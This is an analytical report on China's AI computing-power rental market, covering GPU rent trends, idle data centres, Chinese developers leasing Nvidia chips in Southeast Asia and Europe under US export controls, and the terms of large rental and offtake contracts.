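Some listed companies came to the rental business from other trades. Lettall Electronic (利通电子) made metal parts for televisions, and Sharetronic (协创数据) made storage devices and smart cameras. Their net profits rose by 349% and 339% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Huang 黄 (2026), in *计算机行业深度报告：AI算力短缺或将持续 看好算力租赁行业*, a broker's report that recommends both shares. Most of the industry grew more slowly. Across 20 companies with rental businesses studied by the broker Huatai Securities, median growth in the first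 half of the year was 40.1% for revenue and 11% for profit, according to 东方财富网's *华泰证券：伴随国内算力需求高景气 算力租赁业绩弹性有望持续释放* (2026).

Smaller firms meet demand that larger ones don't. For *AI淘金潮下，算力租赁到底有多赚钱？*, Gao 高 (2026) interviewed a man who had rented out luxury homes until he brokered a server sale in March 2026. He now runs a company registered in Melbourne, with capacity in Kuala Lumpur and Thailand, and has a joint venture with a large listed Chinese data-centre company. He secures Nvidia chips overseas and arranges the shipping, while his partner supplies money, buildings and customers. He turns away AI start-ups with a few dozen staff because he prefers tenants with steady cash flow, such as large games companies.

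A small provider's chips deserve more scrutiny than a large one's. According to the broker Kaiyuan Securities, companies with high-level Nvidia certification receive allocations 30–50% larger than those of ordinary partners and get them 6 to 12 months sooner, while small uncertified firms depend on the secondary market (金融界, *开源证券：算力供需缺口持续扩大 算力租赁行业景气度上行*, 2026). However, even a certified provider cannot have lawfully obtained a B300 for China.

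### iFlytek and the first rentals

The voice-recognition company iFlytek was an early example of a developer using chips it could not buy. The United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2019 over its alleged role in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In 2023, employees told the Financial Times that the company was renting access to A100s and training on other companies' clusters, according to *Media*, ForkLog's summary of the report. They said renting was expensive but workable, and that long-term use was practically equivalent to ownership. iFlytek did not respond to the newspaper, so the account relies on unnamed employees.

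Local governments were making it easier for blacklisted companies to rent computing power. A person close to iFlytek said that US restrictions had encouraged state-backed computing centres, which could collect Nvidia chips and rent them to these companies. An official in Zhejiang province confirmed that local authorities and businesses were building centres that would let blacklisted companies keep working.

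### Cheap servers and rationed services in 2024

By 2024, an eight-chip A100 server rented for about $6 an hour in China ($0.75 per GPU) and about $10 in the United States ($1.25 per GPU), according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, which drew partly on the Financial Times. Resellers openly advertised restricted chips on Chinese social media.

Yet in June of the same year, some of China's best-known AI companies could not serve all their customers. *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services* (Lim, 2024) cites a report by The Information that the video platform Kuaishou had limited access to Kling, its video generator. Moonshot AI was warning users that its chatbot might run short of computing power at busy times. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were asking heavy corporate users to wait.

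The two reports can both be true, because even when the price of renting one server is low, a company may still be unable to find thousands of available chips at the hour its users need them, in a place where its software already runs.

### Why data centres stood idle

Local governments, state-backed firms and property investors launched more than 500 AI data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 only about 150 were operating and up to 80% of the new computing power was unused, according to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*. MIT Technology Review (2025) reported in March that the monthly rent of an eight-chip H100 server had fallen to 75,000 yuan from a peak of around 180,000.

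Many publications reported the 80% figure, but they mostly repeated MIT Technology Review, which had taken it from Chinese media. It is an upper estimate, and its meaning depends on what counts as use. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, distinguishes between chips in a rack, chips allocated to a customer and chips that steadily do productive work. A data centre can install its chips and allocate them to customers without the chips steadily doing productive work.

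Several problems kept chips idle while developers were short of them:

- **Age.** A conventional data centre takes more than three years to build, by Kaiyuan's estimate. Many sites were out of date before they were fully running, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*.
- **Size.** Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each have enough chips for the 26-day training run, but any one of them would need 260 days.
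- **Networking.** Many builders had no experience of AI. MIT Technology Review interviewed a property contractor who had moved into data centres in 2023. A site with slow links between its servers is suitable only for small inference jobs.
- **Location.** Investors built in remote regions because power was cheap there, but slow connections to the big cities made the sites less suitable for inference. Zhengzhou, in central China, handed out free computing vouchers, as TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* mentions.
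- **Timing.** Demand peaks at certain hours, and the same chips may have nothing to do at night.

These mismatches outlasted the slump. At a Shanghai conference in November 2026, Zheng said that surplus and shortage still coexisted, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026).

### Rents in late 2026

Demand for inference has absorbed much of the spare computing capacity. Daily token use in China rose from 100 billion in early 2024 to almost 175 trillion in June 2026, according to official figures that Huang cites. One provider told Gao that investors who bought fast chips cheaply in 2024 and 2025 had expected to recover their money in three to five years, but now expected to do so in about two.

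| Date | Monthly rent, eight-chip H100 server | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Peak before the slump | About 180,000 yuan | 30.8 yuan |
| March 2025 | 75,000 yuan | 12.8 yuan |
| April 2026 | 50,000–60,000 yuan | 8.6–10.3 yuan |
| 30 June 2026 | 65,000–70,000 yuan | 11.1–12.0 yuan |
| 9 November 2026 | 96,000 yuan | 16.4 yuan |

Huang collected the 2026 figures from different sources. The June rent is one supplier's price and the November rent applies to one batch of servers around Beijing, so the table shows the trend better than the exact level. SMM's index was 16.535 yuan per GPU-hour on 20 November, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026). That is close to the last row, but it is only weak confirmation because SMM is also the source of the June and November rents.

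Rents rose by roughly 60–90% between April and November but were still about half their earlier peak. At the exchange rate used above, 16.4 yuan is about $2.40. In late September, the median price of an H100 without a long commitment was $3.42 across 40 providers tracked by the price site GetDeploying. China's older chips may therefore still be cheaper to rent than those elsewhere, as they were in 2024, although the comparison is inexact because leasing a bare server for a month should cost less than hourly access.

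At the November index price, the 6.3 million GPU-hours of the example training run would cost about 104 million yuan ($15 million). A well-funded developer could pay that but would struggle to find 10,000 linked H100s.

Other chips vary widely in price and availability:

- **H200.** The former property agent charges Chinese customers up to 105,000 yuan a month for a server, or 18 yuan per GPU-hour. His machines may be in Southeast Asia, so this is an uncertain guide to rents on the mainland. Kaiyuan reported in August that H200 rents were rising and that customers were taking good capacity as soon as it appeared, at a premium.
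- **H20.** This is by far the most numerous Nvidia data-centre chip in China, and SMM counts it among the main rental models. With Nvidia not shipping licensed chips in early December, supply cannot grow much. Downing had already reported in November that Nvidia cards built to comply with US limits were running short.
- **A100.** Customers still want a chip that Nvidia launched in 2020. In August 2026 SMM recorded the first deals that fixed a price for A100 capacity at a later date, according to 东方财富网's *A100系列首现租赁期货 算力租赁交易形态再进化* (2026).
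- **RTX 4090.** This gaming card rents for 2 to 4 yuan an hour. It can run smaller models, which lets small providers compete for inference work.

For the fastest training chips, providers generally demand leases of one to three years, and customers queue for them, Gao reports.

The rental market is growing, but its size is uncertain. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, put rental revenue at 68 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, up 62% from a year earlier. The usual forecast for the whole year is about 260 billion yuan ($38 billion). Huang compares this with a worldwide forecast of $80 billion, which would give China nearly half the market, but ChinaTalk estimates that China has only about an eighth of the world's AI computing power. The Chinese total probably includes services that the global one leaves out, so it is a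 poor basis for estimating how many accelerators are for rent.

### Beijing's limits on foreign chips

Chinese policy also restricts the supply of Nvidia chips for rent. In late 2025, the government told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese-made AI chips, according to *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today and based on two unnamed sources. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

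The guidance could affect much of the market, because most Chinese data centres have received some state money. One private company had already suspended a project in the north-west that was due to use Nvidia chips. But the sources did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide. It concerned new projects, so a centre already renting out A100s could presumably continue.

If officials apply the guidance widely, Nvidia capacity will increasingly be in older or privately funded centres. A developer that rents from a new state-backed centre will probably get Ascend or other Chinese chips.

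### Training on rented Chinese chips

Inference was the first workload that developers moved to rented Chinese chips. Within weeks of DeepSeek releasing its R1 model in January 2025, the start-up SiliconFlow was running it on Huawei's Ascend cloud, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025). *英伟达GPU租赁价格上涨，摩尔、寒武纪、壁仞等国产算力股走强* (Zhang 张, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Cambricon had adapted its software to the main open models from Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. This makes it easier for providers to offer these models on Cambricon chips, but does not show that anyone can train a new model on those chips.

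There is less evidence on training. Hugging Face describes two cases from 2025. Ant Group, the financial technology company, trained its Ling model on a mix of Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon chips. Baidu used more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips to continue training an existing model. Neither case involved training a leading model from scratch on rented Chinese chips.

Software is a large part of the difficulty. Developers have built their tools around CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving a complex job to another company's chips can cause errors, delays and lower speed. People in the industry told Gao that universities and state-owned companies buy Chinese chips mainly to comply with policy. A developer that rents chips may also spend months adapting its code to one provider's chips and then find that the next provider uses a different make.

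Supply is nonetheless growing quickly. The research firm TrendForce expects shipments of advanced Chinese AI chips to rise by more than 83% in 2026. The chipmaker Moore Threads is working with JD Cloud, the cloud arm of the retailer JD.com, on a cluster of about 100,000 chips for training and inference. If JD Cloud rents it out in large blocks, developers will be able to test whether Chinese chips can handle a long training run before buying thousands of them.

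## Renting outside China

Chinese developers rent abroad mainly to train on chips that no provider can legally offer them in China, especially Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The best-documented deals all predate the November 2026 rule on remote access.

### How an overseas rental works

A typical deal has six steps:

1. The provider finds a customer, often before it owns any chips.
2. The provider orders servers from a manufacturer, which buys the chips from Nvidia.
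3. The provider installs the servers in a data centre outside China and remains their owner.
4. The developer leases the servers, often through a subsidiary in Singapore or the host country.
5. The developer's engineers prepare data and code in China, get them to the data centre and start the training run.
6. When the run ends, the engineers copy the model's parameters back to China.

A provider that finds customers before buying servers avoids being left with expensive machines that nobody wants. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal report (Huang and Lin, 2025), describes a fund that leases out AI servers. Its manager signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia and then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. One investor, who put in $5 million in January 2025, said the fund had urged him to move fast before the rules tightened.

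Chinese companies typically lease from data centres that non-Chinese companies own and operate, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times report. Because the non-Chinese owners buy the chips, the purchase falls outside the headquarters test.

Many developers train models abroad and then run them in China. People in the data-centre business told Caijing in August 2026 that this had become a common compromise, which they called 外训内推, or "train abroad, run at home". Models trained abroad can run on Chinese-made chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* notes. Developers also run models in data centres abroad for customers in other countries.

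### Moving data and models across borders

A model's training data takes up far more space than the model. The 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example come to about 60 terabytes as plain text, and images and video take up much more. How long a data set takes to cross a border depends on the connection. For 80 terabytes, or 6.4 × 10¹⁴ bits, the times are:

- 100 megabits a second: 74 days
- 1 gigabit a second: 7.4 days
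- 10 gigabits a second: 18 hours

In early March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese developer flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, Huang and Lin reported. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers flew because they thought that an internet transfer could take months, so they must have expected an average speed of roughly 100 megabits a second or less. The company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, or 2,400 chips if each server had the usual eight.

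The trip took months to plan. The engineers spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because major changes would be hard to make once the data had left China. They split the drives among four suitcases to avoid raising suspicion at Malaysian customs. They later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters. At 100 megabits a second, 500 gigabytes would take only about 11 hours to send, so a developer that flies its data out can still send the model back over the network.

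Huang and Lin spoke to people involved and cited a company registry document, but they did not name the developer, the data centre or the model. Malaysia's trade ministry did not respond to them, and the government then said it was checking the report, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The account is detailed and plausible, but it describes only one company, so it does not show that the practice is common. A large company with a fast private connection would have little reason to do the same.

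Chinese law limits which data companies can send abroad. Under regulations of March 2024, a company needs a security assessment from China's internet regulator before it exports data that the state classes as important, or personal information on more than a million people in a year. Smaller transfers of personal information face lighter procedures. The rules are therefore less absolute than industry insiders suggested when they told the Financial Times that China's technology companies may not move private data out of the country.

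A developer can train a general model abroad on public web text, but would struggle to train one there on a Chinese bank's customer records. The insiders said that when a client in China wants a model adapted to its own data, that part of the training has to happen in China.

Network delay is a smaller problem for developers renting abroad. Johor, in southern Malaysia, is about 4,500 kilometres from Beijing, and light in a fibre-optic cable needs about 45 milliseconds for the return trip. Real cables take longer routes, which might double the time. During training, the messages that must arrive quickly pass between chips in the same building, so the distance to the engineers hardly affects training speed. A chatbot user would barely notice an extra tenth of a second before an answer that takes several seconds to write. The rules on personal data, which also cover what users type into a chatbot,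 are probably a stronger reason to serve Chinese users from inside China.

### From US clouds to Southeast Asia

At first, Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad from the largest US cloud providers. In 2024, The Information reported that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were offering Chinese companies, including AI start-ups, Nvidia servers in data centres outside China. Many smaller cloud companies in the US, Europe and Asia offered the same. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technology through clouds in third countries, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank.

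The company with the hard drives first used its Malaysian data centre in July 2024, and ByteDance was renting H100s in Malaysia by February 2025. Training in Southeast Asia grew steadily after Washington restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025, according to two people who spoke to the Financial Times.

Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024. Buyers must have ordered many of these before the H20 restriction. Some buyers were probably hurrying to beat the limits on each country's chip purchases that the Biden administration had proposed in January. The Trump administration said in May that it would scrap those limits.

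Singapore and Malaysia became the main locations for renting outside China. Caijing, citing the research firm Structure Research, reported that customers had contracted for less than 400 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, at the end of 2023 and more than 2.3 gigawatts by August 2026. The larger amount would power about a million Nvidia B300 chips, although such contracts can include unfinished sites and ordinary cloud servers. Western companies also rent in the region. In early 2025, a Beijing technology company took over a lease on 200 AI servers in Malaysia originally meant for an American cloud company.

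*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, by the economist Garcia Herrero (2026), says that Chinese companies dominate Southeast Asia's market for rented computing power. Nvidia's sales figures are little help in checking this, because the company bills about 22% of its revenue to Singapore but more than 99% of the equipment billed there goes elsewhere, according to Caijing.

Chinese companies later rented computing power in Indonesia and, according to the White House, Thailand, while Tencent obtained capacity in Japan. Rentals in Thailand should be distinguished from Chinese-owned data centres there. In 2026 the Thai government approved a $24.8 billion TikTok project to add servers in the country, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent run cloud services there, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. The headquarters test covers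 any Blackwell chips that these companies install there themselves.

Europe was part of this market by April 2025, before Moonshot drew attention in November 2026. That April, the London start-up Nscale was trying to raise about $2.7 billion on the basis of a pending deal with ByteDance, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025), which cited an offering document.

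### Reasons to avoid data centres in the United States

Renting inside the United States was also lawful when Tan wrote in May 2026, but there is much less evidence that Chinese companies did so. He thinks they most likely preferred third countries because the US government has more legal and practical power to gather intelligence within its own borders. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, for example, lets it collect information on foreigners abroad from US cloud providers.

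This explanation is plausible, but Tan infers it and cites no Chinese company that gave it as a reason. It concerns who owns the cloud as well as where the servers are. A Chinese developer that rents from Microsoft in Singapore is still using a US provider, which it could avoid by renting from an Indonesian telecom company.

US providers had reason to be cautious because the Commerce Department warned American companies in May 2025 to take steps to stop customers from using US chips to train Chinese AI models. Southeast Asia also suits companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance because they can use the same data centres to serve their cloud customers in the region.

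### What the main cases show

The table lists the cases for which reports give a developer and at least a region.

| Developer | Place | Date | Chips | Status when reported | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Southeast Asia | Reported November 2025 | High-end Nvidia chips; number unknown | In use | Two unnamed people |
| INF Tech | Jakarta, Indonesia | October 2025 | 2,304 Blackwell chips in GB200 racks | Installed | Unnamed people; replies from INF Tech and the provider |
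| ByteDance | Malaysia | Since February 2025 | H100s; number unknown | In use | Unnamed people |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | Reported March 2026 | About 36,000 B200s | Planned | Unnamed people; replies from Nvidia and the provider |
| ByteDance | Norway | 2025 | More than 2,000 B200s | In use | Company filing |
| Moonshot AI | Thailand | Alleged July 2026 | GB300s; number unknown | Used for training, according to the White House | Public statement by a named official |
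| Moonshot AI | Europe | Reported November 2026 | 8,000 or more Blackwell chips | In talks | CNBC report |

**INF Tech in Indonesia.** INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. The Wall Street Journal traced its chips through each stage of the sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres found INF Tech as a customer for the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, which then bought 32 server racks, each holding 72 chips, for about $100 million.

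INF Tech told the Wall Street Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said foreign customers face the same regulations, whether American or Chinese. Neither denied the deal in these replies, which makes the unnamed sources more credible. Lawyers told the newspaper that the arrangement complied with the rules at the time, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*.

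Tom's Hardware and Tan both report that the servers are in Indonesia. The same PC Gamer article says they are in China, which is almost certainly wrong, as the lawyers could hardly have approved an unlicensed shipment of Blackwell chips there. PC Gamer also reports that Inspur, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. Aivres did not respond to the Wall Street Journal.

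INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about three weeks if they ran at the same efficiency. Each chip does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as the H800s DeepSeek used. Tan argues that 2,300 Blackwell chips are enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That may be true of the largest American models, but it understates what a Chinese developer could do with the chips.

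**ByteDance in Malaysia.** In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported a much larger plan, in which a provider called Aolani Cloud would install 500 Blackwell racks, with about 36,000 B200s, for ByteDance. Aivres would supply the hardware, which would cost about $2.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. At the efficiency assumed earlier, such a cluster could complete the example training run in about three days, compared with 26 days on 10,000 H100s.

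ByteDance planned to use the chips for research outside China and for its customers around the world. It was also considering more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

The sources were people familiar with the arrangements. According to a Reuters summary by Tanna and Christy, Aolani said it followed all export rules and aimed to serve several companies, while ByteDance did not immediately respond. Nvidia said that the rules allow clouds outside controlled countries "by design" and that it vets all its cloud partners. In these statements, Aolani and Nvidia defend this type of deal but do not confirm its size.

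The earlier H100 rental is more plausible than the full plan. Aolani was founded only in late 2023 and had about $100 million of hardware at the time, compared with the roughly $2.5 billion it was proposing to install. It was unclear who would pay for the rest, although the parties had reportedly made initial payments.

**ByteDance in Norway.** In an April 2025 offering document, Nscale proposed to give ByteDance access to 27,000 GB200s in Norway, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. In September 2026, company filings showed that Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, had gained access to just over 2,000 B200s there (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). That is less than a tenth of the number proposed, so planned clusters such as Aolani's should not count as capacity in use.

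The filings are also the strongest evidence for any of these rentals, because Nscale prepared them for a planned US stock-market listing. However, Nscale's listing documents did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer, although it provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

**Moonshot in Europe.** In early November 2026, CNBC reported that Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data centre to lease clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips. The company mainly wanted them for inference but was also interested in training capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that it was seeking the chips from neoclouds.

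The German article *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa* (Dobler, 2026) also relies on CNBC, so it does not independently confirm the report. Renting 8,000 chips at the late-November index price for a B300 would cost about $500 million a year, though a long contract would normally be cheaper.

Chinese developers usually train models abroad and run them in China, but Moonshot is interested in running inference abroad. The most likely explanation is foreign demand for its Kimi models. In August it was also discussing with Microsoft, Amazon and Google how to share revenue from Kimi K3, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

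Other Chinese companies were looking for overseas capacity at the same time. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that three people told Reuters they feared tighter US limits on remote access after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The new rule came a week later, and Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

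### Evidence on named models

It is easier to establish that a company rented chips than to find out which model it trained on them. Nscale's filings, for example, show that ByteDance had access to B200s in Norway but not what it used them for.

Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that Alibaba, whose main models are called Qwen, and ByteDance, whose main models are called Doubao, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. A data-centre operator in Singapore, speaking about the practice in general, called it "an obvious choice". Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the newspaper, and Nvidia declined to comment.

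This is reasonable evidence that both companies did some of their training abroad in 2025. It is not enough to show that a particular version of either model was trained on a particular cluster, or that all of its training took place there. The Irish Times also reports, again citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek is an exception and trains its models in China.

The evidence on Kimi K3, Moonshot's model of July 2026, is more specific, but it conflicts. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had trained its models on a cluster of Nvidia GB300s in Thailand to get around US export controls. The US government also says that Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*).

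Bloomberg, however, reported that Moonshot had trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud. Its sources said these were H200s. Alibaba disputed the type of chip but not the deal, according to The Next Web.

Both accounts could be partly right, since a developer may use one cluster for its main training run and others for experiments or later stages of training. Kratsios made his claim on the record, but he was not a neutral source. US officials were also accusing Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model, which the company denied, and the Treasury secretary had said he might add Moonshot to a trade blacklist. The reports support the conclusion that Moonshot used rented Nvidia chips for K3, but they don't establish how much of the training took place in Thailand.

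## What rental contracts contain

A rental contract determines who pays if the chips arrive late, sit idle or become illegal to rent. In the largest disclosed deals, the customer usually commits for three to five years before the provider has bought the chips. The provider must then raise the money and wait for delivery, so an announced contract does not show that a cluster exists.

Rental contracts rarely become public. Listed providers report the value and length of large orders to their stock exchange, but they often withhold the customer's name and the clauses that would matter most in a dispute.

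### The parties to a large rental

A large rental depends on several linked contracts. The table shows the parties to a project in Sydney run by Datasection, a Tokyo company that mainly analysed marketing data until it launched an AI data-centre business in 2024. The details come from the company's filings and from w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026).

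| Party | In the Sydney project | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Nvidia | Supplies the chips that go into the servers |
| Server seller | Inventec, Taiwan | Sells 1,250 servers with 10,000 B300s for $521 million |
| Owner of the chips | Datasection | Buys the servers and sells their use |
| Landlord | DigiCo Infrastructure REIT | Provides the building |
| Lender | Not settled in May 2026 | Would finance the servers |
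| Intermediary | NowNaw Japan | Stands between Datasection and the customer |
| Customer | Unnamed; reportedly Tencent | Pays for at least three years of use |

Nvidia can disrupt a rental contract without being a party to it. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to earn at least 51% of their revenue from non-Chinese customers. A provider that earned most of its revenue from one Chinese customer would fail this requirement even if their contract were sound.

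The intermediary keeps the customer's name out of the provider's accounts but also adds a credit risk. NowNaw has share capital of 10 million yen, about $62,000, and does not disclose its finances. Yet 30.5 billion yen of Datasection's revenue in the year to March 2026, almost everything it earned from AI, came through NowNaw. Datasection's notices mention no guarantee from the customer that would cover a default by NowNaw.

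### From hourly rental to offtake

Customers who rent by the hour can stop at any time, so the provider bears the cost of idle machines. Customers who reserve capacity commit to a number of chips of a given type for a fixed period, but the provider can usually choose which machines to supply. A dedicated cluster is a set of particular machines that only one customer uses, often in a layout that the customer specified.

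In an offtake contract, the customer commits to a long rental before the provider owns the chips. The provider uses this commitment to justify buying them or to obtain a loan. Most offtake contracts lead to a dedicated cluster, but until delivery the customer has only the provider's promise to supply it.

Under a published contract from 2025, the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, a state research body, rented GPUs, bandwidth, storage and technical support for one month, starting the day after it accepted the service. The institute had priority to renew on equal terms. If it left early without 30 days' written notice, it owed 20% of the fees for the remaining period. A provider could hardly justify buying new servers for such a contract.

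HEC Technology, a Chinese supplier of electronic and other materials, signed much larger contracts. It set up a computing subsidiary in April 2026 and announced its first deal, worth up to 19 billion yuan, in May (Tang, *China's Hec Tech Jumps by Limit*, 2026). It followed with a deal worth 10–12 billion yuan in June (Yicai, *China's Hec Tech Pens Second Big AI Computing Services Deal*, 2026) and one worth up to 15 billion yuan in July (Yicai, *China's Hec Tech Jumps After Landing Another Computing Services Deal*, 2026).

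Together, the three contracts could bring in 46 billion yuan ($6.7 billion). The subsidiary buys and installs servers to each customer's specification, and the rental begins once the customer accepts them. A three-month-old company can sign contracts of this size because it does not need to own any servers when it signs.

### Datasection and Tencent

Datasection has disclosed three large contracts, all through NowNaw.

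| Contract | Chips | Term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, July 2025 | 5,000 B200s; later plans use 5,080 B300s | Three years, plus two at Datasection's option | $135 million a year |
| Additional order, September 2025 | Another company's servers | Two years, with automatic renewal | $33.2 million a month in early 2026 |
| Sydney, October 2025, revised that December | 10,000 B300s; originally B200s | Three years, plus two at Datasection's option | $297 million a year, plus a $74 million setup fee |

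Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) and the later notices describe the customer for the Japanese project only as "one of the world's largest cloud service providers". According to Zuhair's *China's Tencent Gains Access to the "Banned" NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 AI Chips*, the Financial Times reported that the customer was Tencent and that its contracts were worth more than $1.2 billion.

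That value matches the filings. The Japanese contract was worth $406 million over three years, and the original Sydney contract was worth $800 million. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025) raised the Sydney figure to $891 million plus the setup fee, bringing the total for both contracts to about $1.37 billion.

Two publications identified the customer as Tencent, but the identification rests on unnamed sources. According to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell chips reach China's Tencent via Japanese cloud service*, one of them was Barron's, and Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, responded, "I don't say yes; I don't say no". Tencent said only that its use of cloud services was legal and transparent.

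There is less evidence that Tencent has used Datasection's own chips. MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection's Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025) reported in December 2025 that thousands of chips were already running for Tencent near Osaka, but Datasection's filings contradict this. The company had postponed the opening of its first Japanese data centre from September 2025 to December, and soon postponed it again, first to March 2026 and then to July. In August it announced a further delay to full operation in both Japan and Australia. So any chips that the customer used in late 2025 were probably the third-party ones in the additional order.

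The Sydney contract works out to $3.39 per GPU-hour, or $3.67 with the setup fee spread over three years. The B300 index price was $4.55 in late 2025, so the customer got a discount of roughly 20–25% for its long commitment. By late November 2026 the index price was about twice the contract price, but the customer benefits from the difference only once the chips are running.

### Contracts announced in China

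The contracts that listed Chinese companies announce often last five years. Xingyun Technology's *Announcement on the Signing of a Major Daily Operation Contract* (2026) and Gaole's *Announcement on Signing a Major Contract for Computing Power Business Operations* (2026) each report one worth billions of yuan. Golden Solar's *Announcement on Signing a Major Computing Power Service Contract* (2026) and a filing by Wuhu Changxin Technology (2026), whose main business is touch displays, report smaller ones.

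| Provider | Announced | Term | Total value | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hainan Huatie | March 2025 | 5 years | 3.69 billion yuan | 738 million yuan |
| Xingyun Technology | 2026 | 5 years | 5.51 billion yuan | 1.1 billion yuan |
| Gaole | 2026 | 5 years | 3.56 billion yuan | 711 million yuan |
| Golden Solar | 2026 | 5 years | 614 million yuan | 123 million yuan |
| Wuhu Changxin | 2026 | 5 years | 262 million yuan | 52 million yuan |

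Wuhu Changxin names its customer, a China Unicom subsidiary in Qinghai province. Golden Solar replaces part of its customer's name with asterisks, so readers of the filing can't tell whether the customer is a model developer, another cloud company or a reseller.

Hainan Huatie's contract shows that signing does not guarantee delivery. In its March 2025 filing, the company warned that it had not yet bought the servers, which would cost more than 2 billion yuan. It had 314 million yuan in cash and more than 12 billion yuan of interest-bearing debt, and had not signed the loans it needed. Even so, its share price had risen 85% since the start of February. The contract ended without any delivery, according to Digitimes' *China's computing power market faces contract cancellations as AI bubble bursts*.

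Golden Solar also ended a five-year, 399 million yuan contract early. Its *Progress Announcement on Major Computing Power Sales Contract* cites only changes in the business environment as the reason. A commentary on the Chinese news site Huanqiu noted that a single computing contract is often worth more than several years of a company's previous revenue, and warned that the sector's figures contain a good deal of exaggeration.

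### Length, minimum payment and prepayment

A long contract protects the provider and its lender if rents fall, and protects the customer if they rise. The right to extend the contract matters as much as its length. Datasection can extend both of its contracts for chips it owns by two years, and the five-year totals in its notices imply that the yearly fee would stay the same. It could therefore hold the customer to the old price if market rents fell, while the customer has no published right to extend if they rose.

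That option could become valuable if the customer is Tencent, because its shift towards Chinese chips for 2027 also affects its spending on computing services, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). If a provider has no right to extend a contract that is shorter than its loan, it relies on renewal to repay the lender.

Under a minimum-payment clause, often called "take or pay", the customer pays for its reserved capacity even if it doesn't use it. The clause protects the provider and helps it borrow against the contract. Without the clause, the contract's announced value is only a forecast of how much the customer will use. The announced value of a framework agreement may also be only a forecast, because these agreements often set the terms for future orders without obliging the customer to place any. Xingyun Technology's *Announcement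 on Signing Major Contract and Framework Agreement* (2026) warns that the parties may adjust either the contract or the framework agreement.

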